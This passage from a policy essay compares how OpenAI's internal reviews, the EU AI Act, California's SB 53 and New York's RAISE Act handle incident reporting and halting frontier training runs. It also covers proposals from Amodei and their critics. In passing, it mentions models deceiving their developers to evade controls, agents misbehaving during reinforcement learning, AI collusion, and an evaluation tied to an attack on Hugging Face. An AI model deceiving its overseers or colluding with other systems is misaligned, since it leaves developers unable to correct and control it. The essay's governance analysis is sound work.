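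The guidelines cover only RL, but by 18 November OpenAI reported that it was using safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. OpenAI's advisory group and board committee may review and oversee these decisions, but no one outside the company has to approve them.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of *general-purpose models with systemic risk*, which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The duties cover risks from a model's development as well as its use, and under the European Commission's guidelines a model's life begins at the start of its main training run. But the Act exempts research and development before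 a model reaches the market, so it is unclear how far the duties apply to a research model that a company never intends to sell.

The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, gives deadlines for a first report. The time allowed depends on the harm and starts when the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
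- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face attack on 20 July. If the five-day limit applied, a report would have been due by 25 July, two weeks after the break-in began. A deadline that starts at discovery cannot make a company notice an attack sooner.

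California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially higher catastrophic risk. A training run could therefore produce a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents.

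| | Duty to report | Duty to admit outside assessors | Duty to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Act and Code | 2 to 15 days | Outside evaluation before release, with exceptions | Signatories continue development only if they judge the risk acceptable |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | No outside audit of training required | No official power to halt training |
| New York | 72 hours | No outside audit of training required | No official power to halt training |

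Of these rules, the Code's commitment to stop comes closest to requiring a pause, but the company judges when it applies. The Code also lists collusion with other AI systems as a possible source of systemic risk, which OpenAI's halt thresholds don't include. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model from the market. The Act doesn't list halting a training run among these measures, though the Commission might argue that a pause counts as reducing risk.

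California requires developers to follow their own frameworks, which could give a voluntary promise legal force. For OpenAI, this rule applies to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to cover California and the EU. That document has no explicit trigger for halting training. It lets leaders approve a model for "continued development" if the remaining risk is acceptable, and if the risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has reduced it. OpenAI's explicit trigger for halting training is in its Preparedness Framework, which it describes as including practices that go beyond the law.

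Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of *high-risk systems*, such as software for screening job applicants, to design them so that people can supervise and interrupt them during use, for example with a stop button. A developer who plans to sell such a system has to prepare for this during development, but Article 14 gives nobody the right to interrupt the training, and it does not apply to an ordinary internal training run.

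OpenAI has also supported Illinois's SB 315 and independent audits in a proposed Massachusetts law. Writing for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) concedes that leading laboratories "largely set their own rules" for these risks. He asks Congress for mandatory national regulation and calls for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

### Should outsiders be able to stop a run?

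On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked Congress for five kinds of rule: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a link between the pace of development and progress on safety. He wants the risk assessments to cover training and internal use as well as release. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), linking pace to safety would make it possible to block training or use if a model's abilities pass set limits without matching safeguards. Anthropic is in effect asking the government to impose on every company a stronger version of the pledge that Anthropic dropped in February, which is consistent if it objected only to stopping while other companies continued.

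The speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exception for safety work. Such a wait gives people time to study a finished model but would not interrupt a run in which agents are misbehaving. Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, though UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research continues.

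Hours later OpenAI's leaders proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove that they had adequate safeguards before crossing a limit. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce this or what part governments would play. OpenAI suggests measuring ability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. RL produces many of those gains, so a limit based mainly on perplexity could fail to reflect what a model learns in the kind of training that caused problems in 2026.

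Supporters of outside authority can point to the executives who put the release schedule ahead of their employees' warnings. The people at risk may also have no connection with the company. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in whether OpenAI's evaluation continued. Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that a laboratory should do RL only if it can guarantee that the RL will not interfere with other businesses, and that it is the laboratory's problem if this is hard to guarantee. A law could also help companies that want to slow down together, because following it would not raise the antitrust problem that a private agreement might.

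Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei's plan makes the regulator a single point of failure and lets rich laboratories write rules that shut out competitors. The first objection applies equally to a company whose leaders can overrule its safety advisers. The second is harder to dismiss because OpenAI and Anthropic are helping to draft the rules, although Lehane wants them to apply only to the few laboratories with the most capable models. President Trump has argued for lighter regulation, saying China could catch up. Amodei replies that stricter export controls on chips would preserve the American lead and leave time for caution.

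Others think Amodei asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports on a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI. Amodei calls a general halt "infeasible and undesirable". In September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to stop development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. They had not become law by early December.

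Speed is the best reason to let developers make the first decision about whether to pause. A government office could not investigate an alert in 30 minutes, and its staff would know less about the run than the people operating it. OpenAI's new "Control Room" can cut off model output within 35 seconds of a stop order. Restarting is less urgent. OpenAI's September repairs took 11 days, long enough for an outside body to examine at least some of the evidence. A law could therefore require developers to pause by default after a serious alert, and give an outside body a say only in deciding when training resumes.

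Outside assessors are beginning to get the access they would need for that. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine, among other things, whether training encouraged models to work against their developers. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. Mowshowitz objects that this falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. The terms he describes do not include a power to stop a run.
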